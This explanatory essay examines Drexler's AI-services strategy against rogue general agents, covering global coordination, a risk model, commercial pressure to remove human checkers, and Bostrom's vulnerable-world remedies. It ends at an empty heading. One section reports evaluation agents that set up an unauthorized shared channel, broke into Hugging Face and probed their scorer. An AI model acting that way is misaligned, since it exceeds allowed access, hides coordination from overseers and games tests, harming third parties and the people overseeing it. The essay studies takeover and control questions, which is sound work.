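# Global coordination to keep general AI agents out of a world of AI services

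## Why would a defense made of services need rules that reach everywhere?

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is a model of advanced AI in which many bounded systems do the work that older accounts gave to a single artificial mind. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each service uses bounded resources and time to perform a task, such as translating a text, designing an engine part, or searching for a better way to train other AI systems. Together the services could cover every task, including building new services. A general agent, by contrast, is one AI system that pursues open-ended goals across many domains, planning and acting with little human direction. Drexler holds that people can have AI at a superintelligent level without building general agents, but he concedes that comprehensive services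 could build them "absent imposed constraints".

He therefore needs some answer to the rogue agent, a general agent that acts outside anyone's effective control, whether by accident or because its builder intended it. In Section 32 of the report, which is five pages long, he concludes that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share human values. Most of the difficulty is in the preparation.

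### The defense in four steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of agents with "superpowers" in hacking, strategy or technology development. Drexler starts by pointing out that, on Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Even an enormously capable agent would therefore have no superpower if the rest of the world had already developed comparable abilities. The services defense aims to develop those abilities first and to use highly capable services for surveillance, security and protection against rogue agents.

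A defense made of services would start with design contests, in which one set of services (the red team) invents attacks and another (the blue team) invents protections, to learn under what conditions the protections hold with an ample margin. Drexler suggests simulations that give the attackers a qualitative advantage and the defenders as large a quantitative advantage as they like. To be thorough, the contests would have to come close, at least on paper, to what Bostrom calls technological completion, the point at which a civilization has every important capability that technology can give. That standard would be hard to meet, because the contests would miss any attack nobody thought of, and those attacks matter most.

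Next, before any threat appears, the defenders build and deploy the security services that did well in the contests, giving them more physical and computing resources than they should need. Surveillance then continues indefinitely, to gather enough information to put reliable upper bounds on what potentially untrustworthy actors could physically do. Security measures also continue, to forestall threats. Drexler expects that well-designed measures could be mild, but concedes that crude ones might require strong interventions or tight limits on actors' physical resources.

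These steps restrict what a general agent can do, but they don't forbid anyone to build one. An agent with no access to factories, laboratories or weapons might run for years without crossing the line. But the steps require an upper bound on what agents can do anywhere in the world, and surveillance that misses even one country can't establish that bound, because the missing country may contain anything. Drexler also sees substantial reason to think that affordable, widely available machines could already support superintelligent-level computation. If he is right, surveillance can't be limited to a handful of giant data centers.

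In section 32, Drexler assumes that highly capable services arrive before general agents do, that nobody obstructs the preparation, and that surveillance covers every untrusted actor. He calls the section an abstract sketch, sets aside "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people want and perceive, and leaves open how the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align well enough to bring about such a world.

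### Before the defense exists, and after

The defense requires very different things of other states while it is being prepared than in the years after it is in place.

The containment rate is the share of rogue agents that the defense stops before they do irreversible harm. During preparation this rate is close to zero or unknown, so other states have to keep everyone on their territory from releasing a general agent. They also have to leave the builders of the defense alone. Drexler's phrase "unopposed preparation" covers both requirements.

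In the LessWrong discussion of Rohin Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a summary of the report, one reader asked why there would be an interval between capable services and agents. Once services were good enough, someone could assemble an agent out of them or use them to design one. Agents would then arrive almost together with the services, leaving no time to prepare. Section 32 argues only that the services *can* come first. Shah replied that, in Drexler's view as he understood it, services could already do any task that an agent could, so a hastily built agent would not be strong enough to take over the world. (Shah himself thought that unified agents tend to work better.) The reader's response is hard to answer. If agents were hardly stronger than the services around them, ordinary policing and military defense would be enough, and the report would not need a section on special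 preparations.

The reader's best guess was that the delay rests on a remark elsewhere in the report that general agents, unlike services, still need conceptual breakthroughs. Shah added that existing training methods produced systems that optimize over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to get from those systems to an agent with long-range goals. Both claims are about the technology of 2019, and neither gives a reason for the delay to last. Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted current AI quite well, although language models had diverged from anything he had anticipated. That judgment is about how people develop and organize AI, and it gives no reason to expect the delay.

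Opposition from states is a separate problem, which section 32 covers only briefly. Drexler expects civilizations as a whole to put enormous resources into a goal as important as their own security. But the money and armies belong to individual states, which watch each other. A page earlier, he notes that nominally defensive systems have offensive uses, so one country's precautions threaten its neighbors. He proposes security services that are impartial and genuinely defensive, but a rival government would have to trust that description or find a way to check it.

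Drexler rejects the rival plan, in which one well-intentioned AI agent takes control of the world, partly because the attempt would provoke preemptive opposition from powerful actors. But a superintelligent security apparatus with worldwide surveillance, built by one country, would look much the same to other countries and could provoke the same opposition. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the imminent arrival of superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who is not developing it. If so, a country can prepare such a defense unopposed only if its main rivals take part, or can at least inspect the work and expect to share in the protection.

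The preparation period requires near-total abstention, but only for a limited time. Once the defense is in place, governments can tolerate some releases of rogue agents, since the security services should stop most of them. However, they have to accept surveillance and security measures on their own soil indefinitely.

### What the number of actors does to the risk

A small model shows how these demands trade off. Suppose that N actors are able to build a general agent, that each has a chance p of releasing a rogue one in any given year, and that the defense has containment rate c. A given actor then causes irreversible harm in a given year with probability p(1 − c). If all these chances are independent, N actors over T years have N × T opportunities to avoid disaster, and the risk of at least one failure is

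risk = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^(NT)

The figures below are illustrative, as no one has measured p or c. All of them take T as ten years.

| Actors (N) | Yearly chance of release (p) | Containment rate (c) | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0 | 39% |
| 500 | 1% | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% | 39% |
| 500 | 1% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 50 | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 99% | 5% |

Five actors and no defense at all are as dangerous as five hundred actors facing a defense that stops ninety-nine rogue agents in every hundred. The growth in the number of actors has eaten the whole benefit of the defense. The quantity to watch is the product N × T × p × (1 − c), the expected number of rogue agents that get through, and in both cases it is one half. Whenever N doubles, the share of agents that escape containment has to halve merely to keep the risk where it was. (How large N is, and how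 fast it grows, is an empirical question with its own literature.)

A tenfold improvement in any one factor lowers the risk from 39% to about 5%, but the political demands differ. Better containment is work for engineers and whoever runs the surveillance. Reducing the number of capable actors means denying somebody a technology, and lowering p means governing the conduct of everybody who still has it.

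In the model, rules that miss some actors are valuable behind a strong defense but almost worthless without one. If a treaty works perfectly on 450 of the 500 actors and has no effect on the other 50, it cuts the ten-year risk from 39% to 5% behind a defense with a 99% containment rate. With no defense, it only cuts the risk from near certainty to 99%.

This is a problem for the preparation period, when c is near zero. At the same value of p, three years of preparation carry a 14% risk with five capable actors and a 78% risk with fifty. The rules therefore have to be closest to universal in the years before the services that might help enforce them are in place.

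The weakest assumption here is that containment failures are independent, and dropping it gives reasons for both reassurance and worry. Suppose the defense has a 99% chance of stopping every rogue agent for the whole decade and a 1% chance of stopping none. The average containment rate is still 99%, but the risk with 500 actors is only 1%, because the failures all happen together. This is reassuring only if the average can be known, and design contests and early successes measure containment only against attacks that people have thought of. A flaw shared by all the security services would not show up in the record until an agent exploited it.

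Suppose a defense stops 99.9% of rogue agents in every test but has a 20% chance of a shared flaw that lets all of them through. With 500 actors, the risk is about 24%, compared with 5% based on the tests alone, and no improvement in test results can bring it below 20%. Cutting the number of actors to five brings it to about 8%. The possibility of a shared flaw therefore remains a reason to limit agent-building even if better engineering improves test results. Releases can also cluster. A leaked design might raise p for hundreds of actors at once, and a defense that copes with five rogue agents a year may not cope with forty in one week.

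c may not stay constant, either. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, expects unified agents eventually to overtake collections of services because their internal structure would be more efficient and they would work harder at improving themselves. Another reader of Shah's summary called the services model a local solution, with no built-in way to stop other people's AI, and doubted that an "AI police" made of services would match one made of agents. If either is right, containment gets worse over time, and a defense that is adequate at launch does little more than delay failure.

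### Deterrence, detection and prevention

Deterrence affects p because actors who could release a rogue agent refrain when they fear the response. Drexler has argued in a talk that anyone who tries to take over the world must at some stage overthrow the government of China, which would come after them if the attempt looked credible. Critics have answered that this assumes the parties are roughly equal in power. A state that kept an advance in computing hardware secret could run services that nobody else could, and its rivals' threats would no longer deter it. The services might even advise their owners that whoever moved first was certain to win. There are also many disruptions short of world domination, and no obvious point at which retaliation should begin.

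The threat of punishment also does nothing about accidents, because a laboratory that sincerely believes its agent is safe has no reason to fear punishment. Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, the scheme that Mowshowitz discusses, avoids this weakness. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. States would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. Sabotage works against careless projects as well as malicious ones, but only if someone finds the project in time.

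Detection therefore matters on every path. Inspectors who find a project before release lower p, and security services that find an agent afterwards raise c. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* ranks detection above prevention and says that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. These two claims depend on each other. Finding an agent after its release is good enough only if the harm is slow or reversible and somebody is ready to respond. Nobody is ready to respond during the preparation period.

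Prevention lowers N by withholding the means of building agents, or lowers p by enforcing a ban on building them. Ngo reports Drexler's view that services would make this much easier, through better coordination and surveillance, "if the political will can be mustered". Ngo himself advises against relying on global coordination to stop people building such agents, because it is hard and humans are generally bad at it. He gives no cases to support this judgment. If he is right, the defense must rely entirely on containment, while N can keep growing.

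AI services can themselves be used to build agents. Drexler expects the capacity for AI research to spread widely, though he allows that accelerating progress could concentrate it in a few hands. Critics argue that both outcomes are dangerous. If everyone has full access to comprehensive services, anyone can order a general agent, so the defense has to monitor everyone. One critic imagines a terrorist group launching a self-replicating space probe under cover of a science project. Restricting full access to a few people would leave the rest of humanity ruled by people it may be unable to remove. Services that refuse dangerous requests would ease this dilemma, but a single provider whose services don't refuse would defeat the safeguard, so the refusal rule also has to apply everywhere.

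Drexler's best reply is outside section 32. He thinks p will be low without intervention because services can already deliver whatever an agent would, so the incentives to build risky agents "appear to be remarkably small". That may be true, but with 500 actors, a yearly p of one in a thousand for each still means a rogue agent every two years on average.

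## Would someone build a general agent anyway?

Drexler expects p, the chance that a given actor releases a rogue agent, to be low because services leave people little reason to build one. The natural objection is that somebody will build one anyway, even if services are as capable as agents and most customers prefer them. One builder is enough to produce a dangerous agent, services would make that builder's work easier, and some builders want things that no service can supply.

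Good services weaken some motives for building a general agent much more than others. A company seeking profit wants work done cheaply, and it will buy a service that does the work as well as an agent would. A company seeking speed may want to remove the people who check each step, and a service that keeps them will not satisfy it. Anyone seeking strategic advantage cannot get ahead with services that everyone can buy. The reader who questioned Drexler's period of preparation, in the discussion under Shah's summary, added that a hastily built agent might let its owner take over the world before the defenses were ready, a prospect that would itself be a motive to build one. Curious researchers, and people who believe on principle that artificial minds ought to exist, want the agent itself, so even a perfect substitute for its output is no use to them. An agent can also go rogue without anyone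 wanting it to.

### The commercial argument for agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known case that ordinary commerce will produce agents. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's 2011 proposal that advanced AI should remain a tool. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the answer to a person, as a map program suggests a route. An agent also carries out the action. Gwern thinks agents will beat tools on both cost and intelligence.

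His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the remaining steps come to dominate the total time. If a person accounts for a share h of the time, improving the machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading system whose human overseer causes half the delay can therefore at best double its speed. Removing the person makes the process 1/(1 − h) times as fast, and this gain grows as the machine improves. If a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of human checking, removing the checker makes it about 1.1 times as fast. If the machine work takes only nine minutes, removing the checker makes the job almost eight times as fast.

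The human checker may also stop being useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By his account, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

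The argument from intelligence is more ambitious. A system that can choose which data to gather, how long to think and what to look up will learn more from less data. For example, a medical trial that is allowed to stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients required by a fixed trial. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

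Language models have weakened the second argument. They acquired most of their knowledge from fixed collections of text, without acting on anything, and Drexler's later update, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, takes them as evidence that strong learning doesn't require action. This doesn't affect the economic argument, because a model that learned everything from text still works faster when a person doesn't have to approve each step.

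But Gwern's "agents" include much more than general agents. A program that drives a car to an address and then stops is an agent by his definition and can be a service by Drexler's. Gwern even counts a network's choice of which part of an image to examine as a small form of agency. His argument gives good reason to expect systems that act, with fewer people supervising them, but it doesn't show that anyone needs one system with open-ended goals in many domains. He also allows that law or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

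### From acting systems to open-ended ones

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah give reasons why someone might build a general agent anyway. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his essay, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding and for writing would share that work. A managing service could assign tasks to the others, but to run complex plans it would need broad knowledge, great planning ability and perhaps arbitrarily long periods of operation, which makes it hard to see how it would still be bounded.

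Ngo also describes how a company might end up with a general agent by small steps, without anyone setting out to build one. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and somebody gives it a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler conceded that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

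Shah expected a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once people could build one. His evidence was that in vision and language, systems trained as a whole had displaced systems that engineers assembled from parts, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. He still expected services to come first, because structured methods need less computing power.

He was largely right about capabilities. Drexler had pictured specialized systems supplying specialized services, and he acknowledges in his update that one language model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He replies that "general capabilities can support focused roles", so one model doing a thousand separate jobs, each with a definite end, still fits his definition of services. That reply is fair, but putting many abilities into one system was supposed to be a large part of what made agents hard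 to build, and laboratories have now done it for ordinary commercial reasons. Drexler says that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument from complexity.

A builder who starts from such a model still has to add a lasting goal, memory, tools and a loop that keeps the model running. Ordinary software called a scaffold provides the last three. By one account, it took somebody only a few weeks in 2020 to connect OpenAI's newly available language model to a computer's command line and try to make it run by itself. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) considers the idea that intelligence and agency are independent and that intelligence is the hard part. It treats this as a reason to lean towards Drexler's view, since a very intelligent system need not be an agent. It seems to me an equally good reason to worry about his view, because if services supply intelligence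 to everyone, the builder of an agent has only the easy part left to do.

### Drexler's answer, and his admissions

In section 12 of his report, Drexler argues that agents offer "no compelling value". People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and none of this requires a system with goals of its own. Services also let developers test components separately, have competing systems check each other's work, and reuse parts that have proved reliable. He grants that scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations will encourage people to build agents, but he thinks military and economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare are stronger motives, and that these don't in themselves require agents.

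In section 27, he answers the argument from speed. He accepts that people will hand over tactical decisions where a fast response determines the outcome, as in financial trading, but quality matters more than speed in strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options, and the person can pick one quickly if necessary. A strategy that people settled over years can still include immediate responses to particular events. He also expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

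This argument is persuasive for heads of government, who like being in charge and have a lot to lose. It is weaker for a company with thin margins, where a long series of tactical decisions may add up to a strategy that nobody chose. Shah has compared the likely human role to his own use of a map program. He nearly always follows the directions but checks that the road isn't closed. Ngo replied that such a person merely holds a finger over the stop button while the AI runs things. Being able to stop the AI has some value, but less if the person has forgotten how to judge when to do it.

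Drexler's argument also largely leaves out people who have no company or country to protect. They may think a small chance of enormous power is worth the risk, even without a convincing case that agents outperform services. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says he leaves important questions largely unanswered, including when people would want agents.

He concedes more than his critics sometimes notice. He accepts that services could build agents (section 29.4) and that these could be autonomous, self-modifying systems of the dangerous kind (section 14.4). He also mentions people who might deliberately build adaptive systems to maximize money, and calls the problems these present "particularly difficult". Because so many people want to build general AI, he concludes in section 12.10 that it will probably be built "unless actively prevented". He repeats the forecast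 in his update, written after language models arrived, where he says that agents have lost some of their value but may be easier to develop than he had thought, and that "their development seems likely".

Drexler and Ngo both expect someone to build general agents eventually. They disagree about how well those agents would compete with services and what the rest of the world could do by the time they appeared. The claim that general agents offer "no compelling value" is about typical buyers, so it can't by itself support a low p for every actor.

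### What laboratories sell and firms buy

By 2026 both sides could find support in the market. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services rather than as one inscrutable, independent agent. Its title is also typical of how people in the industry now talk. Drexler's recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, holds that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows organize task-focused behavior. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website arguing that advanced AI endangers humanity, says laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

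These descriptions are compatible, because sellers use the word "agent" for products that Drexler would call services. An agent that repairs a program and reports back is performing a bounded task. If a firm told the same system to run a subsidiary and keep profits growing, the system would be much closer to a general agent.

Demand for products sold as agents is growing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating earnings stayed at 37%. Firms are therefore expanding their use of agents before there is clear evidence that it pays, which suggests that a modest advantage for services in safety or cost might not stop them from adopting agents. But the survey doesn't show how many firms gave an agent an open-ended goal, which is the figure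 that would test Drexler's prediction.

Agents are also completing longer tasks. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least sixteen hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

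These numbers measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. A model that completes a sixteen-hour task may take much less time and may need help along the way. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks at OpenAI still needed human intervention. Sixteen-hour tasks are also bounded, so completing them doesn't show that a model can do open-ended work. The trend does show that one practical limit on such work, the tendency of agents to lose their way over time, is weakening.

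The AI laboratories' own research is a good place to look for Drexler's division of labor, in which people keep the strategy. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, but OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind those figures. For now these arrangements look more like Drexler's picture than Ngo's. But the trend favors Gwern, because people at the companies best placed to appreciate the danger are handing over larger pieces of work.

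People may also build general agents for reasons other than commercial pressure. *LLMs as a planning overhang* predicts that people will make them anyway "because ML researchers love making things". Drexler's update adds institutional inertia and bragging rights as bad reasons for building powerful unitary agents. Better services would not remove either of these reasons.

### An accident at a leading laboratory

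In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which published its investigation in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

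The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

This is evidence about what can happen by accident, since neither report describes a builder who wanted the attack. OpenAI had given the agents a narrowly bounded task, completing an evaluation, and they still acted well outside it. In section 14.8, Drexler warns that services working together might develop unintended, agent-like behavior. He has also argued that developers can readily prevent collusion by giving systems different roles and keeping critics from remembering earlier exchanges. The incident doesn't refute that argument, because the agents shared a channel they were not supposed to have, but it does show that a leading laboratory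 failed to keep its agents apart.

For some days these agents acted outside anyone's effective control, as a rogue agent does. On METR's reading, though, their purpose was narrow, and the incident is weak evidence that current systems will form lasting goals of their own. It is much better evidence against treating releases as separate events, because one mistake by one actor sent about 700 agents after the same target.

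### Trying is different from succeeding

Someone will very likely try to build a general agent. Drexler and his critics both expect it, and the remaining technical obstacles and costs are shrinking. But the services strategy can survive many attempts. It fails only if an agent escapes containment and does irreversible harm despite the world's preparations.

A general agent built in a world of AI services would be in a much worse position than the one in the usual takeover story, because the well-resourced security services that Drexler describes would already be in place. An agent that a small group built out of curiosity would start with little money and few machines. The modest efficiency advantage that Ngo and Shah expect might not make up for that.

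*LLMs as a planning overhang* warns, by contrast, that tools that plan well may be harmless on their own but would speed up whatever agents eventually arrived. The longer these tools improve before agents appear, the more dangerous the first agents would be. The essay raises the possibility of accelerating research on agents and slowing down planning tools, which is nearly the reverse of Drexler's order. Drexler would have to answer that the defenders get the planning tools too, and get them first. That works if they use the time to build the defense, but in a world with excellent services and no defense, the essay's worry is the better guide.

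The world of July 2026 had not made Drexler's preparations, so we can't infer from the Hugging Face incident what the containment rate would be in a world that had. The incident does suggest where a prepared world would need to look. Drexler writes in section 28.5 that if safety need not greatly slow development, unsafe development "is best viewed as a bad-actor risk". That view encourages a defense aimed at terrorists, criminals and hostile states, whose agents would mostly start with few resources. Surveillance that covered only distrusted actors would have left out OpenAI. An accidental agent could start inside a leading laboratory, near large amounts of computing power, and perhaps inside a company that also supplies the security services.

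## Is this a vulnerable world in Bostrom's sense?

One careless builder among hundreds could defeat the services defense. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks more broadly whether any technology, including AI, could let people wreck civilization unless governments acquire powers they have never had. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful, or a mixture). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

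Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass were enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and somebody else would soon have had the same idea. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have tried to guess what the danger was. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after a few cities had been destroyed, and some people would have hidden their supplies. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without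 glass or electricity, and the police frequently raid private homes.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilization moves far enough away from Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen percent would be about 1.2 billion people now, more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants a disaster just bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. A rogue agent could do much irreversible harm without reaching that threshold.

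The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the current state of the world. States can't watch and intercept people well enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people and states act largely in their own interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

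Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

### Which kind of vulnerability would agents create?

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who does the damage and why. The distinction matters because a remedy for one type can be useless against another.

In Bostrom's Type-1 "easy nukes" story, destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. An attack that does more damage can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. If a five-person team needs a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably be gone within a few years. A cheap general agent used by someone reckless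 resembles the germ if it can copy itself faster than anyone can remove it. It is more like the small bomb if it first has to acquire factories or an army while prepared defenders try to stop it.

Agents are worse than homemade nuclear bombs in one respect, because an agent can go rogue even if its builder meant no harm. Only someone who wants mass destruction would use such a bomb on a city, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million wants this and can't be deterred. With agents, the dangerous group also includes people who are merely curious or careless.

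Type-2a covers powerful actors who have ordinary motives and bad incentives. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so whichever side struck first would survive. His other example begins in 1942, when Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, but Bostrom imagines that they had left a 1% chance and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted those ten years, but they would have feared that Hitler wouldn't wait. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence could likewise force a leading developer to choose between launching an AI before it was safe and losing its lead to somebody who would take greater risks.

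Bostrom models Type-2b, in which a great many people each do slight damage, on global warming. He supposes that the climate is several times more sensitive than it really is and warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. He guesses that less than 1% of annual income might be enough to induce half the world's population to do something slightly harmful. The profitable builders of agents face a larger temptation, since removing a human checker can sometimes make a job several times as fast. But the analogy with warming is imperfect, because emissions accumulate slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Each builder of agents adds a small chance of a disaster that may happen all at once, when punishment would come too late to help.

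A Type-0 vulnerability is a case of bad luck in which everyone involved misjudges the danger, so they would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated. Scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, give or take 2, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had expected to be inert joined the reaction. OpenAI's agents also surprised the lab in July 2026, though on a far smaller scale. General agents as a class don't fit this type, since people have been warning about them for years, but a particular design might carry a danger nobody foresaw. An international ban on known dangers wouldn't cover that design. Careful testing might reveal the problem, but that would help only if less careful builders didn't then rush in.

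For now, general agents look most like Bostrom's race scenario, with some of the risk spread across many commercial actors, as in his global warming scenario. They would come closer to his "easy nukes" scenario if small groups could afford to build them and a single agent could do enormous damage.

### Four ways to stabilize the world

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Preventive policing means stopping forbidden acts before anyone carries them out.

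Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic. He also thinks a successful halt would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He supports slowing down particularly dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Drexler's plan to have capable services before general agents is a version of this approach. Even a short delay can be valuable while people prepare a defense, but Bostrom warns that getting the order right won't solve the problem if attackers keep the advantage over defenders in the long run.

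Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would need. One might be enough, or it might take thousands. His figures follow if the range of possible numbers spans three to six factors of ten, and the number needed is equally likely to fall within each factor. Halving the number of attackers is a change of about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so it prevents devastation in only 5% to 10% of cases. The same reasoning applies to reckless builders of agents. Halving their number would help a lot if disaster depended on one unlucky release, but hardly at all if dozens of such releases were coming.

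That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom doesn't claim it costs that little yet, but he thinks falling prices may soon make it affordable, and savings on ordinary crime might then cover the expense.

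This system might catch someone building a general agent, because the tags show what people type and what is on their screens. The tags would show much less about an agent already running in a data center with nobody nearby, so the system would mainly reduce the chance of a release and do little to raise the containment rate. It would also have to distinguish the forbidden work from ordinary programming. Bostrom says the feasibility of policing depends partly on whether a dangerous act looks different from acts that nobody wants to prohibit.

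Policing at home doesn't stop states from racing, and Bostrom suspects that it could make them more dangerous to each other, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. To restrain states, he wants institutions that can reliably resolve the highest-stakes disputes, even when a state has strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it. Some dangers require both domestic policing and these institutions. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everybody, which Bostrom considers unacceptable. For the purposes of the hypothesis, he adds, one superpower strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else would be enough. But Drexler expects powerful states to resist such a superpower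 before it becomes that strong.

Bostrom thinks it would be risky for governments to wait until the danger is plain. The nuclear powers lived for decades with a danger they all acknowledged and achieved only limited disarmament. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, but the time between a discovery and its first misuse might be hours or days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, although he admits this too would make oppression more likely.

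### Protection or policing?

The services defense could stabilize the world in either of two ways, and Drexler's plan combines them. One is protective technology, which in Bostrom's account removes a vulnerability when it makes stopping the unacceptable damage reasonably affordable. If AI services could secure the world's software, laboratories and power grids so well that a rogue agent had nothing important to seize, governments could stay roughly as weak and divided as they are, and nobody would need to know who was building what. This is the attractive version of the services strategy, and Drexler's design contests between attackers and defenders are meant to achieve it.

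His continuing surveillance of untrusted actors is much closer to Bostrom's policing. Protection and policing can be told apart by what happens if one country refuses to let anybody look inside. Policing would already have failed, while protective measures would still work in the rest of the world, although an agent from that country would test them. The services strategy therefore depends on global coordination to the extent that protection falls short and surveillance has to compensate.

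Bostrom's suggestion for biotechnology lies between the two. Laboratories use machines to make DNA to order, and he worries about a world in which anybody can buy one. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could keep the machines and sell DNA synthesis as a service to researchers, who would send in a sequence and receive the DNA. The provider could check the customer and the order, and a person trying to assemble a dangerous virus would have no machine to use in private.

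An AI provider could similarly sell completed tasks and keep the model that performs them. Most customers would lose little, since they want the work done, and inspectors could watch a few companies instead of eight billion people. Drexler's division of AI into bounded services has a political advantage as well as a technical one, because it puts a checkpoint between the customer and the dangerous capability.

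The example also shows where the arrangement is weak. Bostrom presents it as partial protection against a limited set of dangers. He observes that rules on access to biology laboratories are not coordinated globally, so bad actors can look for a country with laxer rules. He adds that these rules concentrate on materials, while information is increasingly the greater concern. This problem is more severe for AI because a trained model is a computer file, and anyone who steals or downloads it has the machine itself and no longer needs the service. Inspectors would also miss a provider's own mistakes unless they watched what the provider did with its own systems.

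### How good is the evidence?

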